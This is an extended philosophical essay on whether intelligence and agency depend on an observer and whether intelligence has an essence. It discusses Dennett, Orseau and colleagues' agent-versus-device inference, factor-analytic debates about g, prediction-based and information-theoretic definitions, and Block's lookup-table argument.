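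Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A creature with different eyes might not notice the bars in his dot pictures, but they would still be there.

His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. Some groups of cells behave like objects, such as the glider, a pattern of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Mathematicians have shown that such objects could form a universal computer, which could run a chess program, though the machine might take ten trillion cells. An observer who recognised the chess program could predict its next move by working out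 White's best move, instead of calculating the state of every cell through several hundred thousand steps. The observer would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray glider might break the machine.

Observers can balance ease and accuracy differently. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, and Brown, who has found a more complicated pattern with only 5% errors. Both get rich, and Jones may make more because his calculations are quicker. Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for calling either of them wrong.

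Dennett says the same about people. Two friends of a woman called Ella might attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her, and disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. If both predict her behavior well over the years, and neither can find anything in their errors that would improve their account, he holds that no deeper fact determines which beliefs are really hers. But he considers an interpretation wrong if it needs a new far-fetched excuse after each failure.

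### An observer made of two functions

*Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (Frosini, 2008) also uses the Game of Life, but makes the observer part of the definition of intelligence. The observer is a pair of functions. At each step, one gives the perceived state of the thing being studied, with 0 meaning that it is absent, and the other gives the perceived state of its environment. The observer need not be human or even intelligent, but it can distinguish only a finite number of states.

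An entity exists for as long as the observer keeps perceiving it, and its intelligence is the number of steps it lasts after the first. In Frosini's example, the observer perceives a glider from step 0 to step 14, when it crashes into a block, so the glider has an intelligence of 14. An observer whose functions did not identify gliders would not perceive an entity there, so there would be no intelligence to measure.

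Frosini argues that survival should be tested in a world whose dangers are the problems that interest the observer. A chess player should face her opponents' moves, so her immune system is irrelevant. A sequoia outlives a person, but the two should be tested in direct competition, which the person would win. If a pendulum never stopped, an observer that only recorded its swings would conclude that it lives forever, but a human observer can imagine stopping or smashing it, and the pendulum has no defence in that imagined world.

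Under these replies, the verdict depends mostly on which observer and contest are chosen. Someone who already thinks people are more intelligent than trees can choose a contest that people win, and the definition gives no reason to prefer that contest to one that trees would win, such as surviving a ten-year drought.

The theorem behind Frosini's title also depends on the observer. Frosini calls an entity contradictory if it reacts differently on two occasions that look the same to the observer. Suppose the observer can perceive three states of a fighting robot (healthy, damaged or absent) and two states of the arena (crowded or empty), which makes six combinations. If the robot lasts more than seven steps, some combination must recur. If the robot and the arena then always did what they had done the first time, everything the observer saw would repeat in a loop and the robot would never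 die. So if the arena always changes predictably, a robot that lasts that long and then dies must have seemed contradictory at some point. For an observer that distinguished a hundred states of each, the theorem would apply only after about 10,000 steps.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's two stances into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that gives its output for each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a stone, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the path's shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns the heating on when the room is cold" and "it tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play well just by reacting to the position on the board. Describing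 that network as a mechanism requires listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, so "it wants to win at Go" is a much simpler description.

An observer begins with a class of possible devices and a class of possible agents, and gives each member a weight. She then calculates how probable the system's behaviour was according to each class, averaging over its members. Call the result $M_g$ for agents and $M_d$ for devices. If she thought agents and devices equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, gives

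$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their set-up, a device's next move depends on its last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ different rules. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and mostly takes a shortest route. Both may make mistakes.

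| What the triangle did | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Almost 0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Almost 0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 8% |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | Over 99.99% |

The roundabout trip counts as agent-like because the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. But all these results depend on which goals are on the list. If the list had included going round in circles, the first triangle might have looked like an agent too.

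### The same behaviour, a different verdict

Suppose a system's behaviour has a probability of 0.04 under the agent description and 0.01 under the device description. With equal priors, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 80%.

A second observer knows about more kinds of device. She splits the device weight equally between the original devices and the new ones, which on average give the behaviour a probability of 0.17. The behaviour's probability under the device description is now 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.09. The probability of "agent" falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or about 31%, although the system has not changed.

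A richer class of devices can also raise the probability of "agent". If the new devices could never have produced the behaviour, including them would have halved the 0.01 and raised that probability to 89%. The result depends on the prior too. An observer who kept the original figures but initially expected only one system in ten to be an agent would also arrive at 31%.

Orseau and colleagues found a much larger reversal in their experiment. One triangle headed for a balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Judging by their figures, the device description was ahead by about a trillion to one when agents had to keep one goal throughout. Allowing agents to switch goals occasionally put the agent description ahead by about 700 trillion to one.

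An observer can avoid picking a class of devices by hand by admitting every device that a computer program can describe and giving shorter programs more weight. This brings back the dependence on a reference machine. It also blurs the distinction between agents and devices, because one of the programs is an interpreter that works out what a goal-seeker would do and then does it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds only the length of the interpreter to the description, however long the observer watches. If the interpreter took 20 bits, the odds in favour of "agent" could never go much above a million to one, even after years of purposeful behaviour.

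Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But then almost everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time needed for planning in the agent description. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. This is a sensible repair, but the observed system doesn't determine how large the correction should be.

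### Four choices behind "agent"

Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows where the system begins and ends. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, question that assumption too. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each of these conditions, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

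The agent's boundary is the easiest choice to see. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what she is doing with it. To illustrate the source of action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings, whose movement seems to come from the bird itself, with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. But they cite work by Kenton and others in which whether a causal diagram contains an agent can depend on which variables someone included.

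Observers can too easily find goals in a system's behaviour. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees might have the goal of setting rooms to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The problem also arises mathematically, because if every outcome has zero reward, all behaviour is equally good, and no behaviour can rule out that a system is maximising that reward.

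Whether a program is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A program that always makes the same move in the same situation can still make different moves in different situations, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule it follows has to change.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof and no settled principle for choosing a frame. They call the choices "arbitrary", which seems too strong. Their examples show that observers can reach different answers, but not that the answers are equally good. When two people disagree about whether the stick is part of the agent, one may be asking about a person and the other about a person with a stick. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may be a special case, and rest their argument on the other three conditions as well.

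### Intelligence without an agent

Abel and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires agency. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence without reference to an agent, as the ability to produce more examples of a concept when given some. Ng chose this approach partly because AI systems that generate images often have no clear environment or reward.

To make this exact, a tester chooses a family $F$ of tests, each of which gives any item a score between 0 and 1, and a rule $\sigma$ for summarising the scores, such as taking their average. Let $S$ be the examples the system received and $\hat{S}$ its products. The largest gap that any of the tests can find between them is

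$$\Delta = \sup_{f \in F} \left| \sigma(f(S)) - \sigma(f(\hat{S})) \right|$$

where $f(S)$ stands for the scores of all the items in $S$. The system is intelligent about the concept, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if $\Delta \le \varepsilon$.

One of Ng's examples is ChatGPT making pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the only test is a panel of judges, who give real Ghibli frames an average score of 0.90 and ChatGPT's pictures 0.87. The gap is 0.03, so ChatGPT passes. If someone adds a test for consistent shadows, on which the real frames average 0.95 and ChatGPT's pictures 0.60, the gap becomes 0.35 and ChatGPT fails with the same pictures.

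Adding a test can widen the largest gap but never narrow it. If the only test gives everything the same score, every system passes. If every possible test is allowed, one gives 1 to the original examples and 0 to everything else, so at a small tolerance a system has to copy nearly everything to pass. A photocopier would pass any set of tests. Ng accepts that systems relying on memory can be intelligent, and even counts a species that reproduces itself as expressing intelligence, which is far from what most people mean by the word.

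The tests also largely define the concept. In another of Ng's examples, a system that sees a horse as a means of transport and comes up with a car has shown intelligence, but only if no test requires legs.

Ng denies that the choice of tests is arbitrary, arguing that people study the concepts that meet their needs and that a test must be more precise than the tolerance. For example, a test that is wrong by 0.05 cannot confirm a gap of 0.01. The precision requirement excludes tests that are too imprecise, but it does not determine which features to examine.

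Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence? Or "Distinguishability is All You Need"*, has systems question each other instead of taking tests chosen by outsiders. System A is at least as intelligent as system B if, after a conversation, B can tell hardly better than chance whether it talked to A or to another copy of B. The ranking depends on what B can ask and notice. If copies of a trivial program greeted one another with a secret password, an imitator that did not know the password would fail, however capable it was. Mitropolsky has also not shown that the ranking is consistent in general. The paper's proof that A ranks at least as high as C if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C covers only a special class of systems in a modified test.

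### Searle's objection

Searle, who devised the Chinese room, objects that features that depend on an observer are not intrinsic to the system. A banknote has its mass regardless of what anyone thinks, but it is money only because people treat it as money. If a thermostat has a goal only because someone finds it useful to describe it that way, it has no goal in itself. This conclusion is easy to accept for a thermostat but harder for a thirsty person, who seems to want water even if nobody is there to predict what she will do.

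Dennett, in *True Believers*, describes two opposing views of belief. In one view, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether she has a virus, which is an objective fact about what is going on inside her. In the other, it is like asking whether she has style or talent.

Dennett also raised the worry about observers. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones days in advance by tracking particles, without treating anyone as a buyer or seller. If people are not believers from the Martians' point of view, belief might exist only from the point of view of observers who can't make such predictions from physics.

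Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. A real pattern is in the data no matter who looks at it, and some descriptions predict better for every observer who uses them. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that attributing goals is a matter of taste, but it is less convincing about the Martians. Dennett agrees that predictions from physics are more reliable than predictions from goals, and people avoid using physics mainly because the predictions require too much computation. The Martians can do that computation, so adding goals would not improve their predictions.

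Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that such a physicist might still miss the goal that unites an animal's searches for food. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. Bennett doubts that a mechanical account would reveal anything these episodes have in common that the animal's other behaviour lacks. By this standard a thermostat has a weaker claim to a goal, because everything it does goes through one switch.

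Another reply is that a relation can be objective, as with velocity or the fact that chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people. Once someone has fixed the two classes of description, the priors and the record of behaviour, the 80% follows by arithmetic. The formal versions also avoid the regress that would arise if every agent needed an observer and every observer had to be an agent. Frosini's observer is a pair of functions and that of Orseau and colleagues is a calculation, and neither needs goals of its own.

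Searle could accept that the relation is objective and still deny that the goal is intrinsic, just as chocolate can be poisonous to an animal without being poisonous in itself. This objection matters little for a specification, which needs only a set-up that people can agree on, but it is more serious for an essence claim. When a crow opens an unfamiliar bin, something in the crow explains its success, and that does not change when an observer adds devices to her list.

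### The arbitrariness that remains

Neither reply identifies one observer's model as the right one. Testing predictions eliminates the bad models, but several may survive that predict about equally well, take about the same effort to use, and differ on whether there is an agent or what it wants. The thermostat and Ella are both such cases. Watching for longer may not help, since the observers could already agree about all the behaviour. McAllister raised a similar problem about science in general, where data contain many patterns and researchers need some way to tell which are evidence of a real phenomenon.

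Observers can abuse their choice of model more easily when they make it after seeing the behaviour. An observer can make the triangle that changed course count as an agent by allowing changes of mind, or as a device by adding a rule that fits its path. Averaging over a whole class of rules gives some protection, because a rule that fits shares the weight with many that don't, but an observer can avoid this by adding only the rule she needs.

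The best safeguard is to fix both classes of description in advance, test them on new behaviour, and check whether other reasonable classes lead to the same conclusion. If a crow counts as an agent under all of them, the choice of classes hardly matters. But if changing the classes moves the probability that it is an agent from 80% to 31%, neither number means much without the list of devices used to calculate it.

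## Claims about what intelligence essentially is

An essence claim about intelligence names a property that all intelligent things have and nothing else has, and uses it to explain what else they have in common, such as learning quickly and coping with new problems. Someone who makes such a claim thinks that whatever explains how a crow opens an unfamiliar bin also explains how a person solves an equation and how a computer wins at Go.

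A claim about what intelligence essentially is should both identify the intelligent systems and explain what makes them intelligent. Philosophers often use the example that all animals with hearts also have kidneys. If so, a zoologist could identify the animals with hearts without error by looking for kidneys, but kidneys don't explain why blood circulates. Similarly, a test could separate intelligent systems from all others without showing what makes them intelligent.

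### Water and tigers

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made water the standard example of an essence in the 1970s. People could recognise water long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and its molecular structure helps explain why it freezes, boils and dissolves salt. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that it would not be water. If intelligence were like water, an AI system that behaved exactly like a person might not be intelligent, because it worked differently inside. But Putnam had earlier argued that creatures with very different nervous systems seem to share the property of being in pain, which suggests that mental properties may not work like chemical ones.

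*What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (Serpico, 2018) explains the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds and applies it to human intelligence. Natural kinds are groupings that reflect real divisions in nature and so let people infer things about some members from others. Few groupings in biology are as neat as water, and Boyd's account is looser to allow for this. It defines a kind as a cluster of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is necessary, so a tiger without stripes or claws, and with only three legs, is still a tiger. The mechanism distinguishes a kind from a mere list of properties, and it may be one cause or several, inside the members or outside them.

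### Does human intelligence have a single cause?

Serpico starts with the stricter model. The psychologist Nick Haslam holds that a psychological category is a natural kind in the classic sense only if all its members share one cause that directly produces their typical features. Phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder, comes close. People who have it cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance found in many foods, so on a normal diet it builds up and harms the developing brain. Most low IQ scores have no such common cause. One person may have had a head injury, another poor nutrition and another little schooling, and two people with the same score may be weak at different parts of the test. Serpico thinks the same is true of people who do well.

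He also finds a tacit essentialism in research on genes and IQ, where high heritability can be taken to mean that intelligence is mostly an inborn nature that the environment only slightly modifies. Heritability is the share of the *differences* within a population that genetic differences account for. Genes give people two arms, but if everyone with one arm had lost the other in a war, the heritability of having two arms would be zero. Estimates of the heritability of IQ generally run from 50% to 80%, but these figures don't establish what intelligence is, or even how far genes produced any one person's intelligence.

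Boyd's model looks more promising. In the best version Serpico can build, IQ represents a cluster that includes test performances, the mental processes behind them and perhaps some biological features. The mechanism holding the cluster together is *g*, the general factor, so whether this version works depends on what *g* is.

### Three ways to get the same correlations

Psychologists extract *g* by factor analysis, a method for summarising many correlations with a few underlying variables. *g* usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores on a varied set of mental tests. Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that whenever all the tests correlate positively, factor analysis can extract a general factor that correlates positively with each of them. This is a mathematical fact, so extracting *g* does not by itself establish that a general ability exists,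 and the correlations between the tests still need explaining.

Defenders of the traditional explanation, a common cause, have suggested that it might be mental speed or the efficiency of nerve transmission.

Mutualism, on which abilities help one another develop, does without a common cause. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, adapted it from models of ecosystems. If some lakes were better than others on every measure, from water quality to the variety of fish, a biologist would not have to conclude that they had more of some general lake factor. The plants and animals might be supporting one another. In the model, the level $x_i$ of each ability grows according to

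$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $a_i$ is how fast the ability grows, $K_i$ is the limit it would reach on its own, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose a child has three abilities, one of which is memory. Each would reach a limit of 6 on its own, but it also gains a fifth of the combined level of the other two, so all three end up at 10. If memory had a limit of 9.6 instead, it would reach 14, and the other two would rise to 11 even though their own limits stayed at 6.

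Kovacs and Conway propose a third explanation, process overlap theory, which develops an idea that Godfrey Thomson published in 1916. Each test draws on many separate mental processes, and two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. A vocabulary test needs verbal processes and a test of rotating shapes needs spatial ones, but both also need some of the executive processes that control attention and keep a person working towards a goal. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) describe the theory, these widely used processes make all the tests correlate, while the specialised ones make tests of the same kind correlate more strongly with each other.

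A small example shows why the correlations fit all three explanations. Each row of the table gives a different way to generate a person's scores on three tests, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The letters $g, a, v, s, p, q, r$ and $K$ stand for quantities that vary independently from person to person, with equal variance.

| Explanation | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | $g + a$ | $g + v$ | $g + s$ |
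| Mutualism | $K_1 + 0.2(x_2 + x_3)$ | $K_2 + 0.2(x_1 + x_3)$ | $K_3 + 0.2(x_1 + x_2)$ |
| Overlap | $p + q$ | $q + r$ | $r + p$ |

Under every recipe, each pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 0.5. In the bottom row, no process affects all three tests, yet a factor analysis would find a general factor as strong as the one in the top row. If the ingredients follow bell curves, the recipes produce the same distribution of scores once the scores are on a common scale, so testing more people would not help tell the recipes apart.

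Van der Maas and colleagues found much the same with 16 abilities and 1,000 simulated people. The correlations were close to zero when the limits were independent and the abilities did not improve one another. They were about 0.5 when the limits were correlated, as a common cause would make them. They were also about 0.5 when the limits were independent but each ability slightly improved every other, and again a single factor fitted the data well. In that simulation, one person might do well because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for language, and another because nothing held them back.

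Mutualism is statistically equivalent to a model with a general factor only in some cases. If the abilities strengthened one another in a circle, for example, no factor model would be equivalent. The overlap theories are harder to distinguish from a common cause, since Bartholomew and others proved that no statistical method can tell Thomson's type of model from one with *g*. This proof may not cover Kovacs and Conway's theory, which adds more structure.

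### Evidence beyond the correlations

Other evidence counts against a single general ability, though not decisively. Brain damage can harm a person's spatial skills but spare their verbal skills, or the reverse, which would be surprising if both relied on the same ability. Defenders of *g* can reply that the damage affected a specialised ability and left the general one intact. Jensen and Eysenck used similar cases against Thomson, whose theory seems to predict that damage should impair performance on all kinds of tasks. A combination of shared and specialised processes fits these cases better than either extreme.

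Average IQ scores have also risen over time, but unevenly. Gains on some reasoning tests have been as large as 15 points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores rose only two or three points in half a century. A rise in general ability should have produced more even gains. No one has found a biological quantity that could be *g*. Kovacs and Conway consider the condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variation in the general factor.

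Mutualism has some support from child development. In 1949, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test results in their first three years and their results at 18. The model predicts this because its abilities start out unconnected and their final levels don't depend on their starting levels. A defender of *g* could say that tests for babies measure something else. Training may be a better way to distinguish the theories. If practice at one ability during childhood later improved others that share no processes with it, that would support mutualism and might count against the other two explanations.

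Even if the evidence clearly supported *g*, it would not fully establish what intelligence essentially is. *g* explains differences between people, and Kovacs and Conway observe that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but would not have *g*, since there would be nobody to differ from. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of the leading defenders of *g*, agreed that it is not a mental process and that nobody could discover it by studying one person. Similarly, someone might know that engine size explained every difference in speed between cars and still have no idea how an engine works.

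### Serpico's conclusion

Serpico argues that if the critics of *g* are right, Boyd's model fails too, because the cluster would have no mechanism and human intelligence would be only a set of abilities that psychologists had grouped together. He concludes that researchers need not treat intelligence as a natural kind of any sort, and should study the particular processes behind test performance and look for genes that affect those. He compares looking for genes for general intelligence to looking for genes for escaping predators, when genes affect the particular traits that make an animal fast.

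His practical advice seems sensible, but he concludes too quickly that without *g* there is no mechanism. He himself explains that Boyd's mechanism can consist of several causes. If abilities help one another grow, that would keep them together, and human intelligence could be a cluster of Boyd's kind without any general ability behind it. Shared executive processes might also keep the abilities together. Either discovery would be about people, though, not octopuses or computers.

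### Prediction as the essence

A property that all these systems share would have to be more abstract than anything in the debate about *g*. Chen examines six candidates: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. Prediction is the strongest candidate because it offers an account of *how* a system does the other things. To achieve a goal, a system needs some idea of what each action will lead to, or its choices will be little better than random. For example, suppose someone allows half an hour to walk to school. If she notices after 20 minutes that she is only halfway there and starts to run, she has corrected her prediction and acted on the new one.

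Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The definition includes benefit because prediction alone would count a weather forecasting system as intelligent, which most people don't. Prediction alone also wouldn't distinguish between two people who both predict rain when only one takes an umbrella. To benefit from a prediction, a system must think of possible actions and judge how good their results would be. If two people foresee a large olive harvest, and one of them books all the olive presses early and rents them out at a profit, Chen counts her as more intelligent.

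Chen also divides prediction into two types. Reactive prediction is a quick response to something happening now, such as catching a pen as it rolls off a table. Spontaneous prediction, which plants and fungi probably lack, needs no such trigger. It includes making plans, imagining what would happen and revising probabilities when new information arrives.

The definition still seems to admit some systems that few people would call intelligent. One example would be a household battery controller that forecasts the price of electricity every hour, works out what various charging schedules would cost, picks the cheapest and updates its forecast when prices change. It predicts without being prompted, considers several actions and ranks their results. Chen could object that only the owner benefits, but the definition allows an intelligent system to act for the good of something it values more than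 itself, such as a family. This again raises the question about goals, in this case whether a controller values anything.

Chen's definition also seems to exclude a historian who works out from a few letters who forged a medieval charter, since her reasoning is about the past and she may gain nothing from it. Her conclusion could count as a prediction of what other documents will show, but if every correct conclusion is a prediction, the word no longer explains much. The definition also excludes the AI agents now in wide commercial use, because Chen thinks they lack spontaneous prediction or any concept of benefit. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. Either Astra predicted spontaneously and the exclusion is wrong, or spontaneous prediction is less essential to intelligence than Chen supposes.

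Chen presents the definition as an explication in Carnap's sense and leaves open whether it captures the nature of intelligence. An explication can survive some odd cases, but the definition would be harder to defend as an essence claim, partly because Chen accepts that benefit depends on the observer's opinion. When an animal licks its wound, an observer who believes that licking helps wounds heal will see intelligent behaviour, and one who believes it causes infection will not. But whether licking speeds healing doesn't depend on what the observer believes, and that belief doesn't help explain the animal's behaviour.

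### Useful structure as the essence

In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026), the founder of a company that develops AI tools, bases intelligence on a system's internal organisation. Crystals, flames and hurricanes create or maintain order, but they are not intelligent. Djordjevic thinks they lack structure that helps them deal with the world. He defines intelligence as an adaptive system's capacity to acquire, compress and use such structure, with limited energy, time and memory, so that it predicts, controls and recovers better across a range of environments.

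He measures useful structure in bits:

$$C_u = I(M;\, Z \mid H)$$

Here $M$ is the system's internal state, $Z$ is the future events that matter to its survival or goal, and $H$ is what it has observed. The formula measures how much information the internal state carries about those events beyond what the observations already contain. The system's efficiency is the useful structure it gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. Djordjevic adds a third quantity, "adaptive reach", the system's average chance of success over a chosen set of environments.

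His worked example has two signals that are each on or off. One determines which action keeps the agent safe, and the other is irrelevant. One agent learns the rule and stores only the relevant signal. A second memorises a table of all four combinations, and a third stores only the irrelevant signal. The energy figures below are for eight rounds of training, in units of the least energy physically needed to erase one bit.

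| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Memorises the table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.54 |
| Stores the irrelevant signal | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0.00 |

The measure correctly gives no credit for storing irrelevant information. But the agent that learned the rule and the one that memorised the table have the same amount of useful structure, so that amount cannot be what makes one more intelligent than the other. They differ in energy use because Djordjevic assumes that a table takes three erasures per round and a rule takes two. They differ more in reach. The table's reach falls when he adds irrelevant signals that it has no entries for. Reach measures performance across environments, much as Legg and Hutter's score does, and it depends on which environments someone chose.

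The immune system seems to meet the definition, although few people would call it intelligent. It keeps a record of past infections and uses it to recognise and fight later ones, which helps a person survive in many surroundings. Djordjevic allows the structure to be evolved and to be spread over many parts, so he may have to count the immune system as intelligent. He could, but his definition would then cover well-organised adaptation in general, and someone would still need to say what a crow has that an immune system lacks.

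The formula can also give a score of zero to a system that has learned a great deal. Suppose a program starts from a fixed state and learns by a fixed, deterministic rule. Its internal state then depends only on its observations, so a complete record of them already contains all the information the state has about the future. If $H$ is that record, $C_u$ is zero, however well the program plays chess. Djordjevic seems to intend $H$ to cover only the current episode, which avoids this result. But then the score depends on when the episode began, and a long enough episode would bring it back to zero.

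He acknowledges that the goal or condition for survival is a setting of the framework and doesn't follow from physics, and that measuring useful structure remains unsolved. He also says the framework would be weaker if the number of parameters in an AI system (the values adjusted during training) predicted its success at new tasks better than its useful structure did. Passing this test would make useful structure a valuable measure, but it would not show that only useful structure can make a system intelligent.

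### Too broad or too narrow

These proposals leave much about intelligence unexplained. A bacterium that swims towards sugar by comparing the current concentration with that of a moment ago has some useful information about its surroundings, and a chess program has some about the position it evaluates. This information explains why both do better than chance, but not why some people are quick at both arithmetic and vocabulary, how a child learns a language, or why the chess program can't play cards.

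Explanations of why human abilities correlate may not apply to other systems. If the abilities correlate because they help one another develop during childhood, we can infer little about a computer program whose parts were built separately. If they correlate because people's executive processes are limited, a machine with different limits may have a different pattern of strengths. Essence claims therefore seem to face a dilemma. A property broad enough to cover bacteria and computers may explain very little, while one that explains human ability may be found only in people and perhaps related species.

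But a broad property can explain a great deal. Biologists use natural selection to explain both antibiotic resistance in bacteria and the shape of the human hand. They have to add facts about each case, but they can use the general theory to work out which facts to look for. Prediction might work similarly. An animal that can foresee the result of an action it has never tried, whether it is a crow or an octopus, should open an unfamiliar lid sooner than one that relies on habit. Prediction therefore has a better claim than useful structure to explain something across systems, although it may explain only part of intelligence.

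An essentialist can also say that it is too early to expect a definition. Burning wood, rusting iron and breathing look very different, and nobody defining fire in 1700 would have included rust. Chemists later discovered that all three involve reactions with oxygen. They might have missed this if they had insisted on agreeing on a definition of burning first. Someone studying intelligence could likewise begin with clear cases, such as people and crows, and use later discoveries to decide whether slime moulds are intelligent.

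This is a good reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that there is a single thing to find, because investigation sometimes splits a category. Jade, for example, turned out to be two minerals that people had grouped together because they look alike and carve well. Finding the same mechanism in people and crows might also be weaker evidence of an essence than it seems, if they inherited it from a common ancestor and a machine could get the same results another way.

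### Several kinds, or none

Pluralists expect intelligence to turn out somewhat like jade. They think the word "intelligence" covers several properties that deserve separate study, such as the abilities that vary among people, the flexible behaviour of animals and the performance of machines over many tasks. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a kind natural. Brigandt, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about 'natural kinds'*, argues that each recent theory fits some of the kinds that scientists use but not all of them. If he is right, a concept of intelligence could still be useful to scientists even if intelligence is not a kind like water, or even one of Boyd's clusters.

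A drawback of pluralism is that researchers who use "intelligence" for different properties may think they are comparing results when they are not. Coelho Mollo hopes to avoid this with his marks of intelligent behaviour, which are meant to connect the sciences of intelligence without requiring a common mechanism. The marks would give psychologists and AI researchers a shared subject, but they still could not assume that an explanation of one system's intelligence holds for another.

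Eliminativists would go further and stop using "intelligence" as a scientific term. Serpico comes close to this when he recommends studying particular processes instead of general intelligence. A psychologist could then report on someone's working memory, reasoning and vocabulary, and an engineer on how well a program plans or learns from examples. Research on mechanisms would lose little, because the more specific terms are already more informative there.

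Eliminativism is less attractive where people need a summary measure. Kovacs and Conway (2019) deny that IQ measures a general ability, but they keep it as an index of several specific ones. Serpico takes a useful comparison with health from van der Maas and others. Health has no single gene or location in the body, and looking for an organ that produces it would be a mistake, but doctors can still say that one patient is healthier than another and examine the heart or lungs to find out why.

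## Claims about the process or algorithm behind intelligence

Some researchers try to explain intelligence by finding the process that produces it, much as a doctor can explain a patient's good health by describing how the patient's heart and lungs work. Their claims about that process range from modest to very strong. Claims about how people add on paper can vary in the same way, even though the process is simple and most people learn to add the rightmost digits first and carry.

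| Strength of claim | Adding | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| This system uses the method | Maria carries digits when she adds | Human brains learn by correcting their predictions |
| The method is sufficient | Anyone who carries digits correctly will get the right sum | Any system that corrects its predictions will become intelligent |
| The method is necessary | Nobody can add without carrying digits | Nothing can be intelligent unless it corrects its predictions |
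| We should use the method | Schools should teach children to carry digits | Engineers should build machines that correct their predictions |

A recommendation doesn't follow from any of the other claims. Maria may have learned a slow method. Counting on one's fingers is sufficient for adding, but nobody recommends it for five-digit numbers. Evolution produced human intelligence, but it took billions of years, so an engineer would want a faster method.

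The claim that a process is necessary for intelligence comes closest to supporting a recommendation to include it, because any intelligent machine would need it. But the process might achieve very little without others that nobody has identified, or it might develop during training without anyone designing it. There is also no reason to include it in a program that doesn't need to be intelligent, such as payroll software.

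### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that looking up stored replies is not sufficient for intelligence, even if it produces perfect behaviour. He imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might base the replies on what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each new sentence from the judge, the machine repeats this process with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

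This machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. The man is certain to beat one or draw with both, but he needs no skill at chess.

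Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He claims only that looking up stored replies is the wrong sort of process, not that any particular process is necessary. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He cannot say exactly what looking up replies lacks, beyond a certain "richness", but he argues that he doesn't need to, since someone can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

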